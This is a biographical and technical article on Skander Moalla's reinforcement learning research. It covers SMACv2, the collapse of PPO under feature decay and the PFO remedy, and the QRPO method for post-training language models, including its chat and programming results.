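# Skander Moalla: reinforcement learning research at EPFL and the post-training of Apertus

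## Education and first research, 2017 to 2023

Skander Moalla is a machine learning researcher who did his doctoral work at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, and on using it to train large language models. He is the first author of *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), a study of why agents' performance can collapse during long training, and joint first author of Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO, 2025), a method for training language models on scored answers. Moalla writes on his personal site that he also co-led the post-training of Apertus 70B, the larger version of a fully open Swiss language model released in 2025.

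### Reinforcement learning and post-training

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a game, the agent makes many choices in a row, and its objective is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

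The same terms apply to language models. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that a language model assigns probabilities to text and produces an answer by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and the model can give only three answers. It gives a correct lecture full of physics with probability 0.5, a plain correct explanation with probability 0.3, and the false answer that the sky reflects the sea with probability 0.2. These probabilities are the model's policy. A scorer gives the answers 4, 9 and 1 points out of 10, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.9. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected reward rises to 7.2.

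The points in this example are pointwise rewards because each answer gets its own score. A scorer who only reported that the plain explanation is better than the lecture would be giving a relative reward.

Much of Moalla's later work depends on where the training answers come from. Online data are answers that the model samples as it trains, so after the shift in the example, seven out of ten new samples would be the plain explanation. Off-policy data are answers sampled beforehand from the reference model, the fixed starting model, and training discourages the policy from drifting too far from that model. Half of these answers are still physics lectures. Offline data come from other models or from people, and may include a fourth answer that this model would almost never have given. Online sampling keeps the data matched to the model as it changes, but generating new answers throughout training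 takes computation. Usage varies in the field. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) uses "offline reinforcement learning" to mean learning from any static dataset, which would include the reference model's stored samples.

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, such as the plain explanation of the blue sky, by making their text more probable. Alignment then uses rewards or preferences to shift probability among the answers the model can already give. In practice, the process is more complicated. According to *post training llms in 2026*, a talk announcement from Naver Labs Europe, it now involves purpose-built training environments, language models acting as judges, and elaborate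 sequences of reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Degrees and early jobs

Moalla studied mathematics and computer science at Ecole Polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, from 2017 to 2020. He was in the first cohort of its bachelor's programme. He was a visiting student at EPFL, the University of Toronto and Stanford University, where he focused on software engineering and entrepreneurship. He also worked as a research assistant with the Blue Brain Project, EPFL's attempt to simulate a mouse brain.

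As a software engineering intern at Amazon, Moalla built AI tools for its transportation services. In another internship, at the logistics software firm Quincus, he used reinforcement learning to plan "middle-mile" transport, which moves goods between warehouses and depots before final delivery.

He then took a master's in advanced computer science at Oxford in 2021 and 2022. His thesis, which Mingfei Sun and Shimon Whiteson supervised in Whiteson's research lab, was on multi-agent reinforcement learning and policy gradient methods. A policy gradient method estimates how the expected reward changes with each parameter of the policy, then adjusts the parameters to increase that reward. This is harder when several agents learn at once, because the best action for each agent depends on how the others act, and their behavior is still changing.

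### SMACv2 and the trouble with the StarCraft benchmark

The earliest paper on Moalla's list of selected publications, *SMACv2*, belongs to the same line of research. In it, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found the most popular test for cooperative multi-agent learning inadequate and built a replacement. Moalla is the third of eight authors, who also include both his thesis supervisors. The paper appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

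The older test, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), consists of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. During training the learning algorithm has access to the full state of the game, but afterwards each agent must act only on what its own unit observes. This setup suits machines that engineers can train together in a simulator but that must later act alone. By 2022 the best algorithms had near-perfect win rates in most of the battles, so SMAC was no longer much use for comparing good algorithms.

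Ellis and colleagues argued that SMAC had a more basic problem than high scores. Every SMAC battle begins with the same units in the same places. If chance plays no part in a game, a team can win by replaying a fixed sequence of moves, and its agents need only their identity and the timestep. To test how closely SMAC fit that description, the researchers used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. MAPPO is a multi-agent form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm whose collapse Moalla later studied. QMIX learns a joint Q-function, which estimates the reward a team can still expect after a given combination of actions. The researchers trained a "closed-loop" version of each algorithm, which received the usual observations, and an "open-loop" version, which received only the agent's identity and the timestep.

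The open-loop agents did worse overall, but far better than expected for agents that cannot see the battle. With MAPPO, they were indistinguishable on several maps from agents that could see it. On others, such as one with 27 marines against 30, they did much worse but still won often. The open-loop approach failed under both algorithms on only four maps, including "corridor", where six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 attackers.

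In a further experiment on trained QMIX agents, Ellis and colleagues blanked out every feature of the game state and the observations, then fitted a model to predict the agents' Q-values from the timestep alone. The error peaked at about 15% of the average Q-value and stayed between 5% and 10% for most of an episode. This was not much worse than the error with all the features visible, so the agents' Q-values depended little on what they saw.

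SMAC also lacked "meaningful" partial observability, which Ellis and colleagues say requires one agent to see something that is relevant to another agent's choice and that the other neither knows nor can work out. SMAC's units start close together and can see further than they can shoot, so an agent could walk into range and attack whatever appeared without relying on what its teammates saw.

SMACv2 restores randomness to the battles by drawing each team's units and starting positions at random before every episode. The units come from three types per race (StarCraft has three races, with different units). Either the two sides start in mirrored positions across the map, or the enemy surrounds the allied units along four diagonals. SMAC gave all units one fixed sight range and one fixed attack range, whereas SMACv2 uses the game's own values, with a minimum attack range so that melee units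 remain usable. Each race has equal battles of 5, 10 and 20 units a side, and unequal ones of 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. The probabilities of the unit types are the same in training and testing, so agents are tested on new battles similar to those they trained on.

This was much harder for existing algorithms. Ellis and colleagues ran QMIX, MAPPO and two related methods for 10 million training steps, with three random seeds each. Win rates were roughly even on the equal battles and very low on the unequal ones, especially at 20 against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, but that ranking is provisional because MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. MAPPO also did no better than IPPO, a version whose agents learn independently, which suggests that MAPPO gained little from access to the whole map in training.

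The open-loop agents failed on every SMACv2 map. Ellis and colleagues consider this strong evidence that they had fixed the main flaw, but these agents used only MAPPO, and open-loop QMIX agents had learned on a SMAC map where MAPPO agents learned nothing. The masking experiment gives firmer support because it does not depend on the choice of algorithm for the open-loop agents. Hiding all features raised the prediction error by at least 0.12 of the average Q-value on every SMACv2 map tested, compared with at most 0.07 on any SMAC map.

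To test how agents handle hidden information, the paper adds a harder variant, the extended partial observability challenge, in which six allies fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can continue to see it. Every other agent has a probability p of being able to see that enemy, decided by a single random draw. An agent that loses the draw cannot see the enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range. The variant also removes the original's list of currently legal actions, from which agents could infer which enemies were within reach. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps with p = 1, when every agent can see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0, the recommended setting. The maps were hardly easier with p = 0.5. The gap between the results for p = 1 and p = 0 measures how much a team could gain if its agents learned to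 signal to one another through their behaviour.

Ellis and colleagues also recommended testing on several benchmarks wherever possible. Multi-agent papers at the main conferences most often used only one, so a flaw in that benchmark could mislead a whole field.

### Doctoral work at EPFL

By the time SMACv2 first appeared in December 2022, Moalla had a second affiliation, at EPFL. ELLIS, a European machine learning research network with its own doctoral programme, lists his PhD as running from 20 September 2022 to 31 August 2026, on the topic "Reinforcement Learning for Education".

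The project treated teaching as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. A program that teaches has to choose exercises and feedback without seeing what the student knows, and the effect of each choice on the student's progress is delayed and noisy. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of practice, and there were no good simulated classrooms for it. Moalla planned to start by building simulated students, computational models that could learn from a few examples and reason deductively, as people do. Other researchers could then train and compare teaching policies in simulated environments populated by these models.

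His next publication was also about learning from human behaviour, though in robots and cars. Behavior Transformers, a method that Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues developed at New York University, learns from recorded demonstrations without rewards. This is behaviour cloning, the robotics counterpart of supervised fine-tuning. It is harder when people do the same task in different ways. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that learns the average will drive straight into it. Behavior Transformers avoids this by sorting continuous actions into a limited number of groups. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, predicts the next group, and a second output adjusts the group's typical action to fit the situation. Shafiullah and colleagues tested the method on a driving simulator, a robot arm in a kitchen and a block-pushing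 task. They reported that it solved the demonstrated tasks significantly better than earlier methods while still reproducing the main variants in the data.

Moalla, Madeira and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of Behavior Transformers*, independently checked that work for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites participants to test the central claims of papers from leading conferences. The four authors published their report in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications, and released their code as *skandermoalla/bet-reproduction* (2023). Small details can decide whether such a check succeeds. In November 2022, for example, Shafiullah and colleagues corrected two published settings for the block-pushing task, the batch size and the length of history the model sees, so that their code would reproduce their paper's results.

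The challenge accepted 45 of 74 reports. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) report in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* that two of these received the outstanding paper award and three, including the study by Moalla and his co-authors, received an honorable mention. The judges considered criteria such as the depth of the experiments, ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and results beyond the original paper. The honorable mention therefore reflects the care taken in the study and does not indicate whether the original claims held up.

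Moalla's doctoral research meanwhile moved away from education, and none of his six selected publications deals with that subject. Caglar Gulcehre, the EPFL professor who heads the Caglar Gulcehre Lab for AI Research (CLAIRE), became his advisor. They have written papers together on topics ranging from reinforcement learning to more efficient network layers for language models.

The date of the move is uncertain because ELLIS names no supervisor for the education project, and EPFL's staff directory lists Moalla in both CLAIRE and the Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory without start dates. He was working with Gulcehre by 2024, when two of their joint papers appeared at NeurIPS. At CLAIRE he remained interested in reproducibility and built a template for machine learning projects to make experiments easier to repeat. The lab shares the template publicly.

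## Why PPO agents collapse in long training, 2023 to 2024

At CLAIRE, Moalla studied a failure of PPO. An agent can learn a game well and then lose almost all its skill as it keeps training on the same game, even though PPO limits each change to the policy. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) linked this collapse to a gradual decay inside the agent's neural network. The decay also stops PPO's limit from working. Their co-authors were Daniil Pyatko and Gulcehre at EPFL and Razvan Pascanu at Google DeepMind.

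### Trust regions and PPO's clipped objective

A policy gradient method learns from actions that the current policy has just taken. If an update changes the policy too much, those actions are a poor basis for predicting how the new policy will perform. A trust region limits the size of the change so that the estimate of improvement should still hold.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) gives a lower bound on the new policy's expected return, which is the estimated return minus a penalty for the largest change in the policy at any state. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. For the old policy, the bound equals the true return, so a new policy that raises the bound cannot be worse. The bound is very conservative because the penalty is multiplied by a large factor. In the version that *Truly Proximal Policy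 Optimization* (2019) presents, this factor includes 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 when γ is 0.99. Practical algorithms use looser limits and give up the strict guarantee.

PPO's limit is especially simple. The agent collects a batch of experience and then makes several passes, or epochs, over it. One network, the actor, represents the policy, and another, the critic, predicts the return from each state. The advantage A measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. If ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

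min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

The clip function replaces any ratio ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2, the old policy chose an action with probability 0.30, and its advantage was 2. Raising the probability to 0.36 makes ρ 1.2 and the objective 2.4. At 0.45, ρ is 1.5 and the unclipped term is 3, but the clipped term is still 2.4, and the formula takes the smaller. Raising the probability above 0.36 therefore doesn't increase the objective for this sample. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has risen to 0.45, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped term is −2.4. The formula takes −3, so the gradient still pushes the probability down.

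Schulman and colleagues compared clipping, KL penalties and using neither on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. Clipping removes a sample's gradient once its probability ratio passes the limit, but updates from other samples can still move the same probability further.

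### Plasticity and feature rank

As an agent improves, it reaches new states and the returns its critic must predict change, so its training data keep shifting. PPO's repeated passes over each batch may add to the problem by fitting the network closely to that batch before the next one arrives.

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define plasticity loss as a previously trained network's final error after training on a new task, minus the final error of a freshly initialised network trained on the same task. Moalla and colleagues used a related test called capacity loss. They saved copies of the agent during training, trained each copy for a further fixed period to imitate a randomly initialised network, and measured the remaining error.

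They also tracked the rank of the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. For a batch of N states and a layer of D units, these form an N × D matrix. Its singular values measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. The feature rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for more than 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. If the squares are 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the rank is 2. A low rank means the layer describes the states with only a few independent quantities.

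Earlier researchers had linked falling rank and capacity loss in agents that learn Q-functions. They had also seen PPO agents lose plasticity but had not examined the agents' features in this way. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a separate paper from the same month, covers PPO's plasticity loss across several environments and kinds of data shift.

### Training until the features fail

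Moalla and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots (ant, half-cheetah, humanoid and hopper) in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They tested each robot with two activation functions, tanh and ReLU. Atari runs lasted 100 million frames and robot runs 5 million. They mainly varied the number of passes over each batch, using 4, 6 or 8 on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on the robots, with five random seeds for each. Extra passes intensify the effect of shifting data without changing the clipping limits.

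In every game and robot task, the values entering the last hidden layer's activation functions (its pre-activations) grew steadily larger. The actor's feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot settings. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. More passes made the features decay faster, but agents in *Phoenix* and *Name This Game* also collapsed with the standard four passes when they trained for longer, up to 200 million steps on *Phoenix*.

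In the collapsed Atari agents, almost all of the layer's 512 units were dead, meaning they output zero for every state in the batch. The actor's output then depended only on constant bias terms, so the actor gave nearly equal probabilities to all actions whatever was on the screen. This differs from the more familiar entropy collapse, in which a policy becomes so certain of a few actions that it stops exploring. On *Phoenix*, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so the critic did not drive the failure there.

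To rule out a software fault, the researchers reproduced the collapse with modified scripts from CleanRL, a popular independent PPO implementation, and repeated their own results on three computing clusters with the same type of GPU. According to Ecosyste.ms' *python-ml-research-template*, their code is also the worked example for Moalla's Python Machine Learning Research Template. The template lets outsiders rerun a project and lets researchers move it between EPFL's clusters and those of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

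### Why clipping stops working

PPO applies clipping to each sampled state separately. This is reasonable if an update for one state has little effect on the others, for example when their gradients point in unrelated directions. As units die, however, the features of different states become closer to parallel, and so do the gradients. An update for one state then changes the policy in many others.

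*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* proves that if the gradients of unclipped samples align with those of clipped ones, the clipped ratios keep moving beyond the limit. Moalla and colleagues argue that decaying features produce this alignment. They isolate the effect in a toy network with only one live unit.

Suppose the agent has two actions, and the unit outputs 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The last layer multiplies this output by one weight for each action, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. With equal weights, each action has probability 0.5 in both states. The first action has a positive advantage in both states, and ε is 0.1, so clipping should stop its probability from rising above 0.55.

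Let d be the first weight minus the second. Each small update from either state raises d. When d is about 0.067, the first action's probability reaches 0.55 in state y, and y's samples stop raising d. The probability in state x is still only 0.517, so x's samples keep raising d until it reaches about 0.20. By then the probability in y is 0.646, a ratio of 1.29. That 29% increase is nearly three times the permitted 10%, although each state's samples stopped raising d at their own limit.

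If the unit's output in y is −1 instead of 3, the first action's probabilities in the two states always add up to 1. An update that raises the probability in one state therefore lowers it in the other, even though the action was good in both. Clipping cannot prevent this.

The trained agents showed the same pattern. The researchers examined the points in each run where probability ratios fell furthest below the lower limit, 1 − ε. They found no significant correlation between feature quality and the size of the violation while the features were rich, but the ratios fell much lower when the features were poor. On Atari, this drop appeared when the feature rank was in single digits. On the robot tasks, ratios approached zero and infinity before collapse, and the researchers had to cap the averages at 10⁻¹² and 10¹² to plot them.

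Moalla and colleagues describe a possible snowball effect in which poor features weaken the trust region, and the uncontrolled updates that follow damage the features further. Rising capacity loss also leaves the agent unable to relearn what it has lost. The evidence is stronger for the first half of the loop. The toy example keeps the features fixed, so it shows only how poor features defeat clipping. Changing ε in one direction sometimes sped up the collapse and sometimes slowed it, whereas a smaller ε might be expected to slow it consistently if loose updates were the main cause of the decay. The researchers limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse.

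In their NeurIPS slides, Moalla and colleagues summarized the finding as "PPO suffers from a deteriorating representation that breaks its trust region." Moalla also discussed the paper in a short interview at the conference for the podcast TalkRL, which released it in March 2025.

### Proximal Feature Optimization

The proposed remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), extends the trust region from the policy's outputs to its features. PFO adds a penalty to the training loss:

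average of ‖φ_new(s) − φ_old(s)‖².

Here φ(s) is the list of pre-activations in the last hidden layer for state s, and the penalty compares their values before and after the update. If one moves from 1 to 2, another moves from 4 to 2, and the rest stay the same, the penalty for that state is 1² + 2² = 5. The penalty applies before the activation function because a dead ReLU unit passes back no gradient, so a penalty on its output could not revive it. A second version of PFO also penalizes changes in the pre-activations of all the earlier hidden layers.

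Moalla and colleagues tested PFO where collapse had been most severe, with 15 runs per game across the three numbers of passes. On *Phoenix* and *Name This Game*, none of the PFO runs collapsed. The actor had fewer dead units, a higher feature rank and lower capacity loss, and its probability ratios exceeded the limits by much less. The best returns rose only slightly, so PFO mainly helped by preventing bad runs. They set the strength of the penalty roughly, to the power of ten that best matched the scale of PPO's objective, so tuning might improve the results. They also plotted results for the robots but made no comparable claim about them.

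Other interventions were less reliable. Resetting the running averages in the Adam optimiser after each batch, or making one of them decay faster, improved the features on Atari but did not always prevent collapse. Sharing hidden layers between actor and critic helped on *Phoenix* and *Name This Game*, where rewards are frequent, but ruined performance on *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare and the critic's own features collapse. To test that explanation, the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards in *Phoenix*, and sharing became harmful there too.

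### Later tests and a rival explanation

*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO on ten Atari games and also found that extra passes hurt it. Running twice as many copies of the game in parallel completely offset the loss from doubling the passes to eight. Runs with more copies also had higher feature rank and fewer inactive units, which fits Moalla and colleagues' account but doesn't prove that better features caused the improvement.

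Interference between states also occurs in agents that are not collapsing. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that ordinary PPO updates clearly change the policy in states outside the current batch, which makes trust region violations more likely. Penalizing those changes improved PPO's results in most cases. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), PPO's share of inactive units rose over successive tasks in every setting with ReLU. Resetting these units kept their share near zero. In some tasks, the gradients for different inputs still became less independent, so inactive units are only one cause of the alignment that makes clipping ineffective.

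The main challenge, which concerns robots, comes from *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). They studied policies that choose an average action and add random variation with standard deviation σ. They proved that, under mild conditions, gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ as σ shrinks, and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². A learning rate that was safe at a larger σ can then damage the policy.

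They tested this on Slippery Ant, a simulated robot whose floor changes friction every two million steps. Standard PPO collapsed as σ shrank. It performed as well as an agent with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, when the researchers gave it just the σ values from that agent's training. Lowering the learning rate in step with σ² also prevented collapse, but rewards stalled just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

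This explanation cannot account for the Atari results, because those agents choose from a fixed list of actions and have no σ. On robots, the two explanations may overlap. In the agents that Moalla and colleagues trained, σ depended on the features, so a change in σ could itself be a symptom of feature decay. An experiment that held σ fixed while the features decayed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

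It is also unclear whether PFO is the best remedy. Klein and colleagues found that general regularisation methods often outperform those designed specifically to preserve plasticity, but Moalla and colleagues did not compare PFO with common general methods such as weight decay and normalisation layers. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) offers an alternative that partly resets a network's less useful units. This method avoided collapse over 400 million steps on Slippery Ant.

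The largest gap is between these agents and language models, because Moalla and colleagues used small networks without normalisation layers or memory, and no transformers. PPO-style training of language models can also break down. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that existing methods are often unstable or collapse, and that training is steady with a different trust region. Its results concern stability and scores on mathematics problems, so they do not show whether failing features are to blame. PPO's reuse of each batch is also only a mild form of the off-policy problem that QRPO later addressed.

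Moalla's other 2024 NeurIPS paper, *Building on Efficient Foundations*, is about the efficiency of language models, specifically training them with structured feedforward layers. A transformer's feedforward layers normally multiply their input by large matrices in which every entry is a separate parameter. A structured matrix follows a pattern that needs fewer parameters. For example, a full 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million parameters, while the product of a 1,000 × 100 matrix and a 100 × 1,000 matrix is the same size but needs only 200,000.

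## Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, 2025

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization trains a language model on individually scored answers, which can come from the model itself, another model or a person. Simon Matrenok and Moalla, who contributed equally, developed it with Gulcehre at CLAIRE and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) designed Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) to combine the strengths of two groups of algorithms. PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) learn from pointwise rewards but need online data. GRPO samples several new answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. DPO and a related method, REBEL, can use off-policy or offline data but learn only from relative rewards, which are preferences for DPO and differences in score for REBEL. Moalla announced QRPO on Bluesky in July 2025 as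 a method that could use both rewards and existing data.

### The objective and the partition function

All these methods start from the same goal. For each prompt, they look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to it, and a small β lets the policy chase reward. This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

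π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) and π*(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the reference model and the best policy, and R(y) is the answer's reward. The partition function Z makes the probabilities π*(y) add up to 1. It equals the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers.

The three answers about the blue sky had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 4, 9 and 1. With β = 5, their exponential factors are about 2.23, 6.05 and 1.22. Multiplying each factor by its answer's probability and adding the products gives Z ≈ 3.17, and the best policy's probabilities are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08.

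Taking logarithms gives an equation that holds for every answer separately:

β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = R(y) − β log Z.

If Z were known, training would be a simple regression, and the answers could come from any source. The right-hand side would be the target for each answer, and gradient descent would adjust the model until its log-ratio matched that target.

But a real language model can give far too many answers to add up, and sampling doesn't solve the problem because the exponential gives rare, high-scoring answers so much weight that a sample without them badly underestimates Z. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that if rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes around e¹⁰⁰ (a 44-digit number) samples per prompt.

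DPO eliminates Z by subtracting the equations for two answers to the same prompt, since both contain the same Z. It then assumes that the probability of someone preferring the first answer depends on the difference in reward, and fits the model to recorded preferences. REBEL fits the difference in log-ratios directly to the difference in scores. The subtraction leaves only the gap between the two answers, so the probabilities of both can fall while the gap grows.

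### Replacing scores with quantiles

QRPO keeps the regression on single answers and changes the reward so that Z has a known value. An answer's quantile reward is the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than it does. If nine out of ten reference answers score no higher, the estimate is 0.9.

Whatever the original scores look like, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Three answers in ten have a quantile below 0.3, for example, because that is what a quantile means. Z is therefore the average of exp(t/β) for t spread evenly from 0 to 1:

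Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This value is the same for every prompt and needs no sampling. On CLAIRE's project page for *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the three researchers write that the partition function Z depends only on how the rewards are distributed. They therefore reject as "a myth" the common argument that Z is intractable because it sums over every possible answer.

QRPO trains the policy π_θ by minimising the average of

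[R_q(y) − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))]²,

where R_q is the quantile reward. With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is about 0.77. This is the threshold between answers that should become more likely and answers that should become less likely. An answer at quantile 0.9 is 0.13 above it. Dividing by β gives a target log-ratio of 1.3, so its probability should rise to about 3.7 times the reference model's. An answer at quantile 0.5 should fall to about a fifteenth of its original probability, and even the best answer should become only about ten times as likely.

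The quantile is still an estimate, but it is much less noisy than an estimate of Z. With n reference answers and a true quantile q, its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n), or about 0.095 for q = 0.9 and n = 10. When β is 0.1, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of about 2.6. Training has to average such errors out over many answers.

QRPO's solution also resembles best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a scorer keeps the best. Earlier work showed that using the logarithm of the quantile as the reward gives exactly the best-of-N policy, with N = 1/β + 1. Near the top of the scale, the logarithm and the plain quantile rise at almost the same rate, so QRPO's solution is close to best-of-N when β is small. With β = 0.1, N is 11, and the average answer has a quantile of 0.92 under best-of-11 and 0.90 under QRPO's solution. A model that reached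 QRPO's solution would need to generate only one answer instead of 11.

QRPO allows many transformations, including the logarithm. Each changes the shape of the rewards and therefore the best policy, but Z remains a one-dimensional integral that is easy to compute. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

### How the comparison worked

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a preference method that replaces the log-ratio with a length-normalized measure and needs no reference model. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, both of which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

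The researchers used two chat datasets. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training examples, with answers from a Llama model stronger than either starting model. UltraFeedback has about 61,000, with answers from many models and of lower average quality. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. For each starting model and dataset, the researchers tried six sources of training data, three learning rates and three values of β (or SimPO's equivalent). The sources included the original answers and new samples from the starting model, with or without extra supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. This made 216 chat models per algorithm, plus nine for a programming task, for a total of 225.

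Matrenok and colleagues deliberately gave the algorithms equal budgets. They criticise SimPO's developers for searching four times as many settings for their own method as for DPO. They also object to studies that start from a finished chat model and report gains on one benchmark, since such studies don't show where the model got worse. Matrenok and colleagues chose the best version of each algorithm using half of the held-out prompts and reported results on the other half. They lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so their error bars mostly reflect randomness in generating test answers.

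### Chat results

The researchers also tested the selected chat models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions and measures how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4's. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The table gives both rates in percent, with the length-controlled rate first.

| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
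|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 10.8 | 27.6 / 21.6 | 27.2 / 21.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 / 53.7 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 39.0 |
| SimPO | 49.2 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 38.8 / 34.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 / 56.5 | 49.8 / 65.6 | 44.4 / 46.6 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

In their abstract, Matrenok and colleagues write that QRPO "consistently achieves top performance". The length-controlled win rates support this, since QRPO comes first or ties for first in all four columns. On Mistral, though, it leads SimPO by 0.4 points on one dataset and ties it on the other. Its raw win rate on Mistral with Magpie-Air is about three points below those of DPO and SimPO, although each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. DPO also has slightly higher ArmoRM rewards in that setting.

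The most striking figure in the table, 65.6% for Llama on UltraFeedback, also needs the most caution. Controlling for length removes almost 16 points, which suggests that this model's answers were unusually long. Length control instead raises QRPO's average ArmoRM reward, from 0.1504 to 0.1556. If the answers were indeed longer than the reference model's, the extra length raised their scores from AlpacaEval's judge but tended to lower those from ArmoRM, the reward model that guided the training.

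SimPO had the higher uncorrected reward in this setting, at 0.1539. QRPO had the higher length-controlled reward in the final test, but SimPO was slightly ahead on the prompts used to choose the models, at 0.1524 to 0.1517. QRPO's length-controlled win rate of 49.8% is still the best in its column and is a fairer measure of its advantage than 65.6%.

### Programming results

The programming task used 2,641 LeetCode problems for training and held out 228. The reward was the share of a problem's test cases that the model's program passed. After training, programs from the QRPO model passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. The starting model scored 20.9%.

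Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to its direct use of the pass rate, which DPO and SimPO reduce to a preference. But the lead over DPO is small, and on the half of the held-out problems used for choosing models, the two were nearly level, at 31.6% and 31.7%. REBEL's result also complicates the explanation, because REBEL uses the size of the difference between two pass rates but did worse than DPO, which only learns which program passed more tests.

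### How many reference answers, and which β

Before training, QRPO needs scored answers from the reference model to estimate quantiles. For training on Magpie-Air's original answers, one to three reference answers per prompt were nearly enough. The original answers came from a stronger model and mostly scored higher than anything the reference model produced, so more comparisons added little information. Off-policy answers fall in the middle of the reference model's range, where a finer ranking helps, and performance rose steadily as the researchers generated more reference answers.

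The best source of data also depended on β. At 0.1, off-policy data needed relatively few reference answers to do better than offline data. At 0.003, the high-quality offline data gave the best results, and off-policy data needed many reference answers to come close. In the main comparison on UltraFeedback, QRPO had only three reference answers per prompt. When QRPO trained Mistral on random pairs of the model's own answers, no checkpoint improved on the starting point, while the other three algorithms made progress.

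QRPO's best chat models used values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003. At β = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.99, so training lowers the probability of almost every answer in the training data. Scores can still improve because the model lowers bad answers more than good ones, and the freed probability tends to go to even better answers. However, the loss does not control where that probability goes, and Matrenok and colleagues saw models improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. They consider such low values of β unsuitable for a general assistant such as Apertus, since a narrow chat test would not reveal damage to other skills. For large projects they recommend a β closer to 0.1 and several rounds of training, with new samples and an updated reference model in each round.

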